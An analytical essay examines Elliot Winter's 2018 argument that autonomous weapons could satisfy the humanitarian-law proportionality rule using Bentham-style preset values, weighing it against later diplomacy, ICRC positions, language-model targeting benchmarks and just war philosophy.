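# Elliot Winter's 2018 article on autonomous weapons, proportionality and utilitarianism

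## The article and the law it applies

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict, governs how the parties to a war may fight. Under proportionality, one of its central rules, a party may not launch an attack if the civilian harm it expects would be excessive in relation to the military advantage it anticipates. Until now, people have applied this rule by judgement.

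Elliot Winter's *Autonomous Weapons in Humanitarian Law*, published in the Groningen Journal of International Law on 31 August 2018, examined whether a machine could comply with the proportionality rule. Winter, then a teaching fellow at Newcastle Law School, answered with "a tentative 'yes'". He reasoned that proportionality is a utilitarian rule. Utilitarianism judges acts by the balance of happiness over unhappiness they produce for everyone affected. Jeremy Bentham, who gave the theory its classic form in the eighteenth century, also set out a method for calculating that balance. Winter proposed that states adapt this method to war, set the values of the various gains and harms before deployment, and have the machine do the arithmetic.

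Winter deals only with IHL in international armed conflicts, meaning wars between states. He leaves aside the law on when a state may resort to war, human rights law, and the ethics of killing by machine, and he does not try to write the final algorithm. The most important omission is distinction, the IHL rule that parties may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Winter accepts that a weapon must tell targets from non-targets before it can weigh proportionality, but he leaves that problem for another article. His conclusion that an autonomous weapon could comply with the proportionality rule therefore assumes a machine that can already recognise a tank, a bus and the people standing near them. A weapon that miscounts the civilians around its target will misjudge proportionality even if its calculations are otherwise correct.

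### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Winter takes his definition of an autonomous weapon from a 2012 directive of the US Department of Defense. It is a weapon system that, after activation, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". No agreed international definition existed in 2018. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the UN's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems, has a similar core phrase, "identify, select, and engage a target".

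The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that acts as guardian of IHL, explains how autonomous weapons work in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a 2025 position paper. A person activates the weapon, and its sensors then measure things such as heat, movement, shape or radar signals. When the readings match a general "target profile", such as the radar signature and speed of a type of military vehicle, the weapon applies force. The user does not know in advance exactly what, when or where the weapon will strike. This process does not require artificial intelligence, and some weapons that use it are crude.

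A remotely piloted drone falls outside the definition because a person flies it and decides when to fire. Defensive systems are harder to classify. Phalanx, a gun that shoots down incoming missiles, and the sentry gun Super aEgis II need no further human authorisation once they are running. Even a landmine arguably qualifies. Winter acknowledges this but sets such systems aside because his subject is offensive, advanced and mobile weapons. The possible forerunners he names are Taranis, an unmanned combat aircraft from BAE Systems, and Atlas, a humanoid robot from Boston Dynamics.

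Winter bases this distinction on how a weapon is used more than on its technology. A ship's gun that fires at a missile over open water seldom endangers civilians, so the proportionality rule seldom applies. The rule would apply all the time to a mobile weapon that hunts vehicles through a town.

### Proportionality in Additional Protocol I

The main treaty text is Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 51(5)(b) prohibits an attack on a lawful target if the expected incidental harm, meaning civilian deaths, injuries and property damage, would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Article 57(2)(a)(iii) requires those who plan or decide on attacks to refrain from launching any that would fail this test. The ICRC's study of customary law, which Winter cites, found that the rule also binds states as custom,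 whether or not they have joined the Protocol. The Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court makes a breach a war crime where the harm was "clearly" excessive.

Suppose destroying an enemy fuel depot would halt a tank force for a week. If the depot stands alone in a field and the commander expects the blast to break the windows of one farmhouse, the attack is plainly lawful. Hardly anyone would defend the attack if the depot stood against an apartment block with two hundred people at home and the commander expected most of them to die. If the commander expected twelve deaths, competent officers could disagree, and the Protocol doesn't specify how many civilian deaths a given military advantage can justify. The rule compares expected harm with expected advantage, so a commander who reasonably expected little harm has not broken it just because the strike turned out badly.

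Winter usually restates the rule as a requirement that the gain from an attack outweigh the harm. This simplifies the treaty wording, since "excessive" does not obviously mean "greater", and his comparison with utilitarianism relies on the simplification. He also places under proportionality the ban in article 35(2) on weapons that cause "superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering". That ban mainly protects combatants, while his argument about calculation concerns the rule protecting civilians.

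Winter argues that human judgement has made it possible to apply a word as loose as "excessive". He cites the 2003 judgment of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia against Stanislav Galić, who had commanded the Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo. To decide whether an attack was disproportionate, the trial judges asked whether "a reasonably well-informed person in the circumstances of the actual perpetrator", making sensible use of the information available to the perpetrator, could have expected excessive civilian casualties.

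The Galić test presupposes the judgement of both a court, looking back at the attack, and an imagined person in the commander's position. "Excessive" means what that person would consider too much, and no formula defines it. Winter calls humans "the yeast to proportionality's bread". He also cites the legal scholars Michael Newton and Larry May, who argue that generations of repeated use have given the rule a fixed core that soldiers now share. Even if they are right, a tacit understanding among soldiers is of little use to a programmer, who learns from Galić whose judgement the machine should match but not how that person reaches it. It also matters whose circumstances count. When an autonomous weapon fires, the closest equivalent to a perpetrator may be an officer who activated it some time earlier, using information that is now out of date.

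### The argument in five premises

Winter does not number his steps, but his argument comes apart into five claims:

1. The deployment of autonomous weapons is inevitable.
2. For some decades at least, machines will be able to apply human judgements but not to make them.
3. Proportionality is a utilitarian rule.
4. Bentham's hedonic calculus, his method of judging an act by adding up its pleasures and pains along seven dimensions, can therefore apply it.
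5. Preset values, the numbers or weights for gains and harms that humans fix before deployment, could protect civilians better than the judgement of soldiers in battle does.

Unlike Winter's other claims, his claim that autonomous weapons are inevitable bears on whether his calculus is needed, since even a workable one would be unnecessary if the weapons were banned. He presents his proposal as perhaps the best compromise available once an outright ban has failed, so he has to show that a ban has failed or will fail.

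### Is deployment inevitable?

Winter did not think that a weapon's existence guarantees its use, and pointed out that states had banned blinding lasers pre-emptively, through a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty that restricts certain weapons. He was persuaded instead by how states were behaving over autonomy. In 2017 the UK Ministry of Defence promised that its weapons would always remain under human control, but it reserved the word "autonomous" for systems that could understand "higher-level intent and direction". No machine of the time came close to that, so Britain could develop a good deal without breaking its promise. American policy called for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and critics replied that the appropriate level might sometimes be none. Russia argued that regulation was premature while no working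 examples existed.

The diplomacy also looked unpromising. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* recounts that parties to the CCW held informal expert meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016 before they set up the Group of Governmental Experts. The group's first session was postponed from April to November 2017, and one commentator whom Winter quotes called the discussion "chaotic and ultimately inconsequential". By Winter's count, only 22 states supported a ban, none of them a global military power, though the list included Pakistan, which has nuclear weapons. Meanwhile, some ninety countries were operating unmanned aircraft to which they could add autonomy.

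One bad session after three years of informal meetings is weak evidence that anything is inevitable. Winter's stronger argument is the strategic one that the major powers already regarded the freedom to develop these weapons as essential to them, and that a ban without those powers would not have stopped deployment.

Eight years after the article, states have fielded autonomous weapons. The ICRC now says they are used in contemporary conflicts. It lists mines, some loitering munitions (which circle an area until they find a target) and close-in defensive guns among the weapons that are already autonomous or have an autonomous mode. An AFP report from September, published in Geo News as *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), also says countries are developing and using weapons that select and strike targets without human intervention.

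But militaries use these weapons very differently from what Winter had in mind. According to the ICRC, they typically aim them at missiles, radars and warships, mostly in places where no civilians are present. Many of the weapons stay fixed in one position, and a human operator supervises almost all of them in real time and can intervene. The evidence is weaker for armed drones that pick their own targets. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, cites activists who say such drones have appeared in select instances in conflict zones but have not been widely rolled out. Most deployment so far therefore avoids the problem Winter set out to solve, because there is no civilian harm to weigh where no civilians are present. However, the ICRC warns that militaries have begun to loosen these limits on where they use autonomous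 weapons and what they target.

The UN talks partly revived. In 2023 the CCW parties told the expert group to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", and the Dutch chair began circulating a draft. Automated Decision Research counted 42 countries that supported negotiating on the basis of that draft in September 2025, and more than 70 a year later (*Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026).

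According to the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a July 2026 draft would have prohibited the use of any autonomous weapon whose effects the user could not anticipate and limit as IHL requires, and it called for human judgement and control and for realistic testing. The ICRC wanted to add a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and to restore a provision from earlier drafts that limited autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. Such targets remain military, whereas a bus that carries soldiers in the morning may be carrying commuters by the time the weapon finds it. The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after what Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes as heavy watering down.

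The decision then passed to the CCW's review conference in Geneva in November. Midway through the week, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 governments in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). This figure is not comparable with Winter's 22, since a binding instrument could permit many autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. In 2018 Winter saw a choice between a ban, which he thought would never come, and agreed values for the machines. The count shows that a binding instrument is now a third option with wide support.

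The CCW works by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block a decision, even one with wide support. Løvold, who writes for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, tracked changes to the text through the last night. An early proposal called for states to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. By about two in the morning on Saturday 21 November, the "protocol" had become an "instrument" "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to that phrase and to the verb "negotiate", and by half past three both had been removed. The parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". ABC News also reports that they agreed to "elaborate" an instrument, with a deadline of 2028 and no commitment to binding rules.

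In a statement reproduced by Ziegler (2026) in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, the Swiss foreign ministry welcomed a mandate to begin drafting and called it a significant step. Foulkes (2026), in *Killer robots*, reported for NPR that the talks had failed to deliver binding rules. Both accounts are accurate, because states have agreed to write a text by 2028 but have not decided whether it will be binding.

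Winter was right about the politics of the major powers. The United States and Russia were keeping their options open in 2018 and still are, and no agreement reached in Geneva requires either of them to stop. But "inevitable" is still too strong a word for the particular future he described, in which mobile offensive weapons operate among civilians. Militaries have mostly held back from that so far, and they could keep these voluntary limits or write them into law. Løvold expects the states that want a treaty to pursue it outside the CCW, where no single government has a veto. Campaigners against anti-personnel landmines did this in the 1990s and won a treaty banning the mines completely, though the United States and Russia never joined it.

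## Whether a machine must judge or can apply human judgements

A machine that could weigh an attack as well as a good officer does would not need preset values. Winter thought no such machine would exist for decades, but that a less capable one could still comply with the proportionality rule by applying human judgements rather than making its own.

Making a judgement about proportionality means deciding how much civilian harm a given military gain can justify. Applying one means working out what somebody else's decision requires in the case at hand. Suppose a panel of officers and lawyers decides that destroying a type of missile launcher can justify at most two expected civilian deaths. A weapon that finds such a launcher, counts five civilians beside it and holds its fire has applied the panel's judgement. It can do this without the panel's reasons for setting the limit at two. Winter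 writes that machines would simply carry out calculations, "albeit very complex ones", without understanding what proportionality is about.

The need for preset values follows from this. If machines cannot judge, people must do so, and if nobody is present when the weapon fires, they must do so beforehand and put the result in a form a computer can use. Winter considered handing the hard cases back to a person, an idea he took from a German ethics commission on self-driving cars. As he reads it, the commission would return control to the driver whenever a car had to choose between one life and another. He thought this would not work for weapons, because there may be no time or the enemy may be jamming the signal. Such choices are also rare for a car, whereas a weapon operating among civilians would face them constantly.

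Winter cites two main authorities for his view of machines. One is a 2012 task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense. It described autonomy as a "capability of the larger system" that combines human and machine abilities. Winter took this to mean that human judgement will remain essential to proportionality even if machines replace soldiers on the battlefield. The passage supports only the weaker claim that the people who design and deploy a weapon shape what it does, which would be just as true of a machine with excellent judgement. The task force was describing how military systems fit together, and its description doesn't limit what the machine part might learn to do.

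Winter based the limit on a survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, two philosophers who study artificial intelligence. They asked hundreds of experts to name the years by which high-level machine intelligence would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075. Winter concluded that advanced machine cognition was "at least twenty years away" and that for some decades there was "no question of truly thinking machines".

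The survey does not support that. The median expert put the odds at one in ten by 2022, only four years after Winter's article, and at even by 2040, so Winter treated the middle of a wide range as its lower end. The question was also about machine intelligence in general, and a machine might learn to weigh one kind of harm against one kind of gain long before it could do everything else.

### What machines can do

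Winter described modern artificial intelligence as limited to applying clearly defined rules to facts. That description was already out of date in 2018. In 2013 researchers published a program that learned to play Atari video games from the screen images and the score, and by 2016 a Google program had mastered the board game Go. Nobody had written either program's tactics down as rules. *The Compatibility of Autonomous Weapons with the Principle of Distinction* (Winter 2020) cites both programs.

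Winter could reply that people still decided what counted as winning. The makers of a weapon that learns would likewise choose its training examples and its goal, so human judgement would enter through the training. But the panel in the launcher example could no longer look up the figure it had approved, because the figure would be spread across millions of numbers inside a network. The ICRC regards this kind of opacity as disqualifying because, in its view, nobody can lawfully use a weapon whose output the user cannot understand, predict or explain. It adds that a weapon whose functioning can change through machine learning after an attack has begun would probably be indiscriminate by nature. This gives Winter a better argument for explicit preset values than the one he made. States might want the values written down because they need to inspect them, however capable the machine is.

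Winter's prediction of "decades" has also held up poorly. Language models, which learn from text rather than hand-written rules, can now discuss open-ended legal problems in ordinary prose, and armed forces already use them. Shoker and Dorsey (2026), in *Testing the Limits*, report that the United States used language models to identify and prioritise targets in Iran. These are decision-support tools, which advise people and do not fire, so they fall outside the definition of an autonomous weapon, but their work is close to what Winter expected humans to keep doing for a generation.

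Researchers have begun to measure how well such models handle the law of targeting. In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine of them 136 scenarios drawn from real conflicts since 1945, with the names and places disguised. The scenarios contained legal traps such as human shields, heritage sites, infrastructure with both civilian and military uses, and attacks whose proportionality was in question. Each model recommended a course of action. A panel of three language models then marked the answers using checklists that three experts in military law had drawn up from the legal principles.

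The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, complied with the law in 92% of the decisions that raised a legal constraint, followed by GPT-5.4 Pro at 88.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 85%. Three large open models scored between about 76% and 82%, and three small ones between 31% and 38.5%. Disproportionate force was the most common type of violation, at 38% of the total, though this figure does not show how often a model got proportionality wrong. The leading models' errors tended to be subtle, such as misjudging proportionality when an attack served several competing objectives, while the small models often approved strikes on hospitals without accounting for their protected status.

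These results rule out the idea that machines can do nothing with proportionality unless a programmer has supplied the numbers. They date from January and February 2026, and stronger models have appeared since. But two features of the test limit the conclusions. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 marked the answers and were also among the models tested. More importantly for Winter, the experts had turned proportionality into a checklist before the test began. A high score therefore shows that a model's answer agrees with judgements humans made in advance, which is very nearly what Winter meant by applying a judgement. It is much weaker evidence of how a model would handle cases on which the experts had no settled view.

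The test also casts doubt on how mechanical "applying" is. Li and colleagues found that models mostly broke the law because they failed to notice that a legal limit applied. The same thing could happen with preset values. In the launcher example, the weapon has to work out whether the vehicle is a launcher, and whether the five people are civilians or the launcher's crew, before it can use the number two. This leaves the weapon to make some of the judgements that Winter assigned to the panel.

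A weapon whose link has been jammed cannot consult a large model in a distant data centre and must use whatever model it carries. When Li and colleagues ran the small models on a gaming laptop, they took roughly half a minute per decision and almost never met a five-second limit. Compressing the models made them somewhat faster but much less accurate, and Llama-3.2-3B fell from 31% compliance to 7.5%. A weapon could carry better hardware than a laptop, and small models improve quickly, so these results may not hold. Still, the tested models did worst in the same situation that led Winter to rule out human control.

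Another experiment handles proportionality more cautiously. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) tracks how often language models choose purely civilian targets in simulated conflicts and treats any such choice as an apparent breach of distinction. It also tracks strikes on dual-use infrastructure, but a high rate there "does not signal illegality" and only shows how often someone would need to assess proportionality carefully. This design makes sense because it is fairly easy to count civilian targets but not excessive attacks.

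Human judgements don't provide a firm standard for assessing a machine's either. In *Unreliable protection*, Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues asked legal and moral experts in eleven countries, military officers in two, and laypeople to make proportionality decisions. The follow-up article *In Bello Proportionality* discusses the study's conclusion that experts could not reasonably converge on how many civilians an attack may kill as a side effect. This counts against Newton and May's claim that soldiers share a fixed core of understanding. It also means that a model could disagree with one expert because it agrees with another.

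A written test also leaves out most of what happens in a war. Shoker and Dorsey argue that evaluations should cover the whole arrangement of model, data, operators, chain of command and pace of work. Some Israeli soldiers in Gaza reportedly had twenty seconds to validate a target from a list of 37,000, which would leave them hardly any time to use their authority to judge. A model that does acceptably on a benchmark may behave quite differently in that setting, and so may the soldier.

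### Who must assess an attack, and when

Even a perfect score would not settle whether a commander may leave the decision to a model, because the legal dispute over autonomous weapons is about who owes the duty and when. Similarly, law firms require partners to sign much of the work that junior staff do, but seldom because the juniors cannot do it.

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I addresses some of its duties to "those who plan or decide upon" an attack. The ICRC concludes that human commanders and combatants must determine whether an attack is lawful and must answer for the result. In its view, machines may carry out technical tasks, but a person must decide whether those tasks are enough for the particular attack in its circumstances. On that reading, people would still hold the duty even if machines became better tools.

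It is less clear when an attack begins, and the ICRC acknowledges that views differ. Its own view is that every engagement by an autonomous weapon is an attack that starts when a human activates the weapon. It reasons that humans must make the legal assessment, and that no human takes part in choosing the target after activation. It also points to the treaty rules on mines, several of which apply from the moment somebody lays the mine. On this view, whoever activates the weapon must be satisfied that every strike it might make will be lawful, whatever triggers it, across the whole area and for as long as the weapon is active.

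So the ICRC accepts assessment in advance, and its objection to preset values concerns how far in advance they are set and how much the assessor knows. The number of people near a target is a fact that a weapon with good sensors could establish at the last second. How much one civilian's death counts is a weight, which a state could fix in peacetime without obvious absurdity. Military advantage is harder to handle because sensors can't read it from the target and its value changes during the war. Destroying the fuel depot would halt a tank force for a week, but if the enemy has already lost those tanks, the depot is worth little, though it looks the same to a sensor. The ICRC makes the general point that destroying identical objects can bring different advantages as the wider military situation changes.

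A value fixed months earlier could satisfy the rule only if somebody checked, close to the attack, that it still suited the operation. Even that check may not be enough, because attackers must cancel or halt an attack, if feasible, once they can see that it would be disproportionate. The ICRC infers from this continuing duty that advance instructions alone are not sufficient precautions. As a remedy, it would confine autonomous weapons to places without civilians and limit how long they run, how far they range and how many strikes they make. These limits would let a commander foresee nearly everything the weapon might do, but they would also leave very little to calculate with Winter's calculus.

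Martin (2025), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Proportionality*, agrees with Winter that states are unlikely to prohibit these weapons. But he argues that proportionality demands complex, contextual judgement, and that autonomous weapons would probably struggle to apply it reliably and predictably in some settings. He therefore doubts that the existing rule is adequate and would adjust IHL itself to govern their use, whereas Winter wanted to adapt the machine's instructions to the existing rule.

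Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), by contrast, argue in *Out of the Loop* that a fully autonomous system "is never entirely human-free". Somebody has to program it to work within set parameters, and an operator has to decide to use it in a particular battlespace. They think existing law already controls that decision. Some conceivable weapons would be unlawful in themselves, and others only if misused. They add that a ban could sacrifice weapons that might harm fewer civilians than the alternatives. By their account, no such weapons had yet gone beyond the design stage, so this was a hope about future machines.

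A post on the Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, goes further and states that armed forces already use autonomous weapons in compliance with proportionality. Its test is whether a reasonable commander would authorise the deployment. Such a commander would need training in what the weapon is likely to do, and generally would not send it on a long-range unsupervised mission or into unknown territory. In *Beyond the Ban*, Trabucco and Heller instead compare the weapons with human soldiers, and call scholars who insist that machines will never comply "techno-pessimists". It is fair to ask for this comparison, given how much human experts disagree, but it helps establish only which would do less harm, and not whether the law lets a commander hand the assessment to a machine.

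The two camps are closer than their conclusions suggest, because both rely on a human decision to send the weapon out. They differ over how uncertain later events can be when that decision is made. The permissive writers therefore support Winter's argument less than he might hope. An operator who chooses a particular battlespace has made a judgement about it that a panel sitting months before the war could not have made. A mobile weapon that searches a town for targets on its own is also close to the kind of mission the blog post would rule out.

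Preset values could still be lawful as part of a commander's own decision. Captain Megan Ezekannagha, a US artillery officer, describes something like this in the Lieber Institute's *Fighting at Machine Speed* (2026), which discusses AI tools that recommend return fire against enemy guns. Commanders already issue attack guidance that matches a response to each type of target, and units can build it into the software. She would have them check the inputs regularly, specify who may approve changes to the estimates of civilian harm, and keep every fire command editable. She argues that if operators cannot change or override the system's output, the system is in effect making the proportionality determination, even when a human formally authorises the shot. A fully autonomous weapon running on preset values fails that standard because no operator is there to change its output.

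### Winter's later views

Winter's position has since become more restrictive, starting with distinction, which he had earlier set aside. In 2020 he argued that distinction requires "the capacity to exercise judgement based on situational awareness". He wrote that machines might by then observe and recognise things better than humans, but that their capacity for judgement remained far more limited. He concluded that using autonomous weapons based on the technology of the time would be unlawful. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) disputes this line of criticism, arguing that critics of the weapons misunderstand the principle and define autonomous weapons too broadly.

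The 2020 conclusion is strictly compatible with the "tentative 'yes'" of 2018, which concerned only proportionality and assumed a machine that could already tell targets from civilians. In practice, though, it ruled out such a machine. It also raises a question about consistency, because in 2018 Winter accepted that a weapon could apply human judgements about proportionality without making its own. If distinction needs judgement on the spot, it is hard to see why proportionality, usually thought the vaguer rule, would not.

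Winter returned to the subject in a 2022 article on autonomous weapons and the principles of IHL, and then gave evidence to a House of Lords committee on AI in weapon systems. According to Newcastle Law School's *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems* (2023), a briefing from his own university, he told the committee that AI could perform specific tasks such as image recognition but lacked the advanced reasoning needed for "assessing acceptable collateral damage", which is the proportionality question. His written evidence stressed meaningful human control. His view of machines is much the same as in 2018, when he also denied that they could judge, but his recommendation has changed from setting the values beforehand to keeping a human in control.

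Winter's most recent statement is *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them*, a commentary he wrote for JURIST in July 2026. He draws on a list of requirements from the chair of the UN expert group, which includes a responsible chain of command, fixed mission parameters, a means of deactivation and a defined area of operation. He thinks the list lacks a requirement that the operator be able to intervene. He prefers strict supervision, partly because AI systems can inherit racial and gender biases from their makers and training data. He says the "safest option" is to always place the weapon under the operator's direct control and subject to intervention, but he does not say that every weaker arrangement is illegal.

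A rule that a person must always have control is still hard to reconcile with the 2018 proposal. Winter turned to preset values because he thought a weapon could not always hand control back to a person, either because time was short or because communications were jammed. The rule excludes the missions for which he designed those values. But the commentary does not mention the 2018 article or discuss proportionality, and neither the stated conclusion of the 2020 article nor the university's account of his evidence expressly withdraws the earlier claim. Winter may have abandoned it, or he may still think preset values could work in a machine good enough to use them.

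## Whether proportionality is a utilitarian rule

People who fix a weapon's values before deployment need some idea of what those values should measure. Winter takes his measure from Bentham's principle of utility. An action conforms to this principle when its tendency to increase the happiness of the community "is greater than any it has to diminish it". In *Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, Bentham defined the community's interest as the sum of its members' interests, so judging an act means adding up what it does to each person. In an earlier statement, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jeremy Bentham*, he made "the greatest happiness of the greatest number" the measure of right and wrong.

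Winter calls Bentham's test and the proportionality test "expressions of the same concept". In his account, an act passes Bentham's test if it brings more pleasure than pain, and an attack passes the proportionality test if it brings more military gain than harm.

Winter compares an act that gives an individual more happiness than unhappiness with an attack that gives the attacker more gain than the harm it causes. Someone who swallows bitter medicine gets both the bad taste and the cure, but in an attack the attacker gets the gain while other people suffer the harm. Bentham's principle can handle that only in its community version, which treats attackers and victims as one group and counts everyone's happiness equally. The parallel therefore holds only if IHL also counts everyone equally.

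Winter acknowledges that utilitarianism has critics. The philosopher A. J. Ayer observed that one can say without contradiction that some pleasant things are bad, so "right" cannot simply mean "productive of pleasure". Immanuel Kant tested an act by asking whether everyone could follow the principle behind it, a question that adding up the results cannot answer. Winter also mentions politicians and doctors who used utilitarian language to excuse atrocities, above all the Nazi eugenics programme, though he thinks some of them perverted the theory. His main answer is that utilitarianism "here needs no defence" because, rightly or wrongly, the law has already adopted it.

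This reply is fair, since a lawyer who explains how a tax works doesn't have to show that the tax is just. But it makes Winter's argument depend on whether he has described the law correctly, and he offers little evidence for his description beyond the parallel itself.

### "Excessive" harm and harm that exceeds the gain

Suppose a strike will save ten civilians on the attacker's side. Under Winter's test, the attack is lawful if the commander expects it to kill nine civilians near the target, and unlawful if the commander expects it to kill eleven. The treaty's standard is whether the deaths would be "excessive" in relation to the advantage. That word doesn't set the limit at ten, so nine deaths might be excessive and eleven might not be.

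Philosophers have defended both stricter and looser limits than Winter's. In *Proportionate Defense*, McMahan describes a strike that would save twenty innocent civilians but unavoidably kill ten others. He judges it disproportionate because killing people is worse than allowing others to kill them. On that view, killing nine to save ten is clearly wrong.

Hurka, by contrast, thinks in *Proportionality in the Morality of War* that a government may give its own civilians' lives more weight than the enemy's, and so may kill somewhat more enemy civilians than it saves of its own. He compares the government to a father who can stop his daughter's attacker only with a grenade that will also kill bystanders. Hurka thinks the father may throw it even if more than one bystander will die, though not if the number is too high. On this view, killing eleven enemy civilians to save ten of one's own might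 be permissible.

Both men are writing about morality, and McMahan says he is not reporting or interpreting the law, so their disagreement doesn't establish what the treaty means. But it shows that people can weigh civilian deaths against lives saved without agreeing that the limit is where the two numbers are equal.

Some other writers share Winter's reading. *Proportionality and combat trauma* (2024) states that the principle requires a war, or an action in war, to achieve "more goods than bads". Hurka cites James Turner Johnson, a historian of just war thinking, for a similar view about the decision to go to war. He cites the philosopher Douglas Lackey for the looser view that a war is proportionate unless it does much more harm than good. Hurka rejects both views, partly because they count every good a war produces.

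Winter could make his formula stricter by giving harm extra weight. His basic test is *H* ≤ *G*, where *H* is the expected civilian deaths and *G* is the expected gain in lives. The stricter test would be *wH* ≤ *G*, where *w* is greater than one. Winter hoped that states would choose to add such a weight. McMahan gives an illustration, which he admits is artificially precise, in which killing five people as a side effect of saving 100 is proportionate and killing six is not. That would put *w* between about 17 and 20.

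A programmer could use such a number, but it doesn't follow from Bentham's utilitarianism. If killing six people would save 100, attacking leaves 94 more people alive than holding fire, yet a weight of 17 or more on the deaths it causes would forbid the attack. A utilitarian might still support a weight above one on the ground that commanders tend to overestimate the advantage they expect. That weight would correct for error, so it should shrink towards one as forecasts improve, whereas McMahan's reason for the weight would still apply if forecasts were perfect.

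### Whose welfare counts

The largest gap between the two tests concerns enemy soldiers. An article in Boston Review explains that under the standard rules of war, harm to enemy combatants does not count against a military action. According to *Proportionality and Necessity in Jus in Bello*, the traditional reason is that combatants are liable to any harm that weakens their side's war effort. Hurka thinks an army may kill virtually any number of enemy soldiers to save one of its own. He points out that viewers of the film *Saving Private Ryan* do not worry that the rescuers might kill too many Germans.

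Bentham's utilitarian calculation includes the deaths of combatants, which the proportionality rule leaves out. Suppose a strike on a fuel depot would kill forty conscripts asleep in their barracks and one civilian caretaker. A commander applying the proportionality rule would weigh only the caretaker's death against the military advantage, whereas a utilitarian would weigh all 41 deaths against whatever good the strike would do for everybody.

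The law is just as selective about gains. Military advantage belongs to one party, and that party may be in the wrong. An invader who destroys the defender's radar has gained a military advantage, even if the invader's victory would make nearly everyone worse off. The law still counts the advantage, because the preamble to Additional Protocol I applies its rules to all sides regardless of their causes. Hurka rejects this as a matter of morality. He thinks military advantage justifies killing civilians only because of the further good it leads to, so soldiers without a just cause can never satisfy the moral version of proportionality. A utilitarian would also have to look beyond the advantage to the good it leads to. A weapon that ran Bentham's calculation faithfully for an aggressor would therefore hold its fire most of the time, and the aggressor probably wouldn't want it.

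The moral rule also leaves out many kinds of benefit. A war might end a recession, speed up scientific research or please soldiers who are tired of training. Hurka argues that none of these can help justify killing, though all of them would add to the happiness that Bentham counted. McMahan partly disagrees about economic benefits. He imagines a war that increases an arms dealer's sales, but in which a strike unavoidably destroys the dealer's stockpile of expensive weapons in an unoccupied warehouse in a third country. The profit can offset the loss because both fall to the same person. But he doubts that profits for some people could ever make up for the deaths of others. Bentham's method ignores that distinction because it adds up gains and losses regardless of whose they are.

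IHL looks more like utilitarianism in its treatment of civilians. The treaty protects them whichever side they belong to, so Hurka's preference for one's own civilians has no obvious basis in the text. The philosophers Michael Walzer and Avishai Margalit defended equal treatment with an example that *Three Problems with the “As-If” Thesis of Proportionality* (2014) discusses. In it, the militant group Hezbollah has seized Manara, an Israeli kibbutz, and Israel wants it back. Walzer and Margalit vary who the endangered civilians are and argue that the limit on collateral damage should always be the one Israel would set for its own captured citizens. The 2014 article is sceptical and notes that they avoid the details of their own cases.

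The law also treats human shields in a fairly Benthamite way. Under the Protocol, one side's use of shields does not release the other from its obligations, so a shield's death apparently counts in full, as it would in a utilitarian sum. By contrast, Hurka quotes writers on the Vietnam War who held the guerrillas mainly responsible for the deaths of the peasants they hid among, a view that might let the attacker discount those deaths.

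### Limits that no gain can remove

Winter accepts that distinction comes before proportionality and that killing civilians can never count as a military gain. This limits how utilitarian the law can be. If bombing a residential district would break the enemy's morale and end the war a month early, with fewer deaths overall, a strict utilitarian would have to consider it. IHL forbids it regardless, because the district is not a lawful target and proportionality applies only to attacks on lawful targets.

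Many just war theorists explain this prohibition by the doctrine of double effect, which holds that intending harm, as a goal or as a means, is worse than foreseeing it as a side effect. Bombing homes to spread terror uses civilian deaths as a means. Bombing an arms factory may be permissible even if the attacker knows that some people nearby will die, because their deaths are a side effect, provided they are not out of proportion to the goal.

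Trumbull (2023) takes double effect to be the moral theory on which the legal rule of proportionality rests. He argues that the doctrine cannot justify foreseeable harm to innocent civilians and that the rule is morally flawed because it permits such harm, though he would not discard it entirely. If he is right about the rule's basis, it rests on a rival to utilitarianism. Neither he nor Winter can settle this from article 51, which names no moral theory. This is a problem for Winter, whose argument requires the rule's utilitarian basis to be beyond dispute.

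McMahan disputes the kind of claim Winter makes. People often call proportionality the consequentialist part of just war theory, the part that judges acts by their results. McMahan thinks this is "highly misleading" if it means more than that proportionality concerns consequences, because it also matters how the consequences come about. He compares two strikes that each save twenty civilians. The first kills ten other civilians. The second kills ten enemy soldiers who alternate between fighting and working as medics, and ten civilians die because each soldier would have performed a life-saving operation on one of them the next day.

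McMahan judges the first strike disproportionate and the second proportionate, because the second prevents ten civilians from being saved rather than killing them. A utilitarian would rank the strikes the other way, because the first leads to ten deaths and the second to twenty, including the medics. Readers may not share McMahan's intuition about the medics, but those who do are considering more than the number of deaths.

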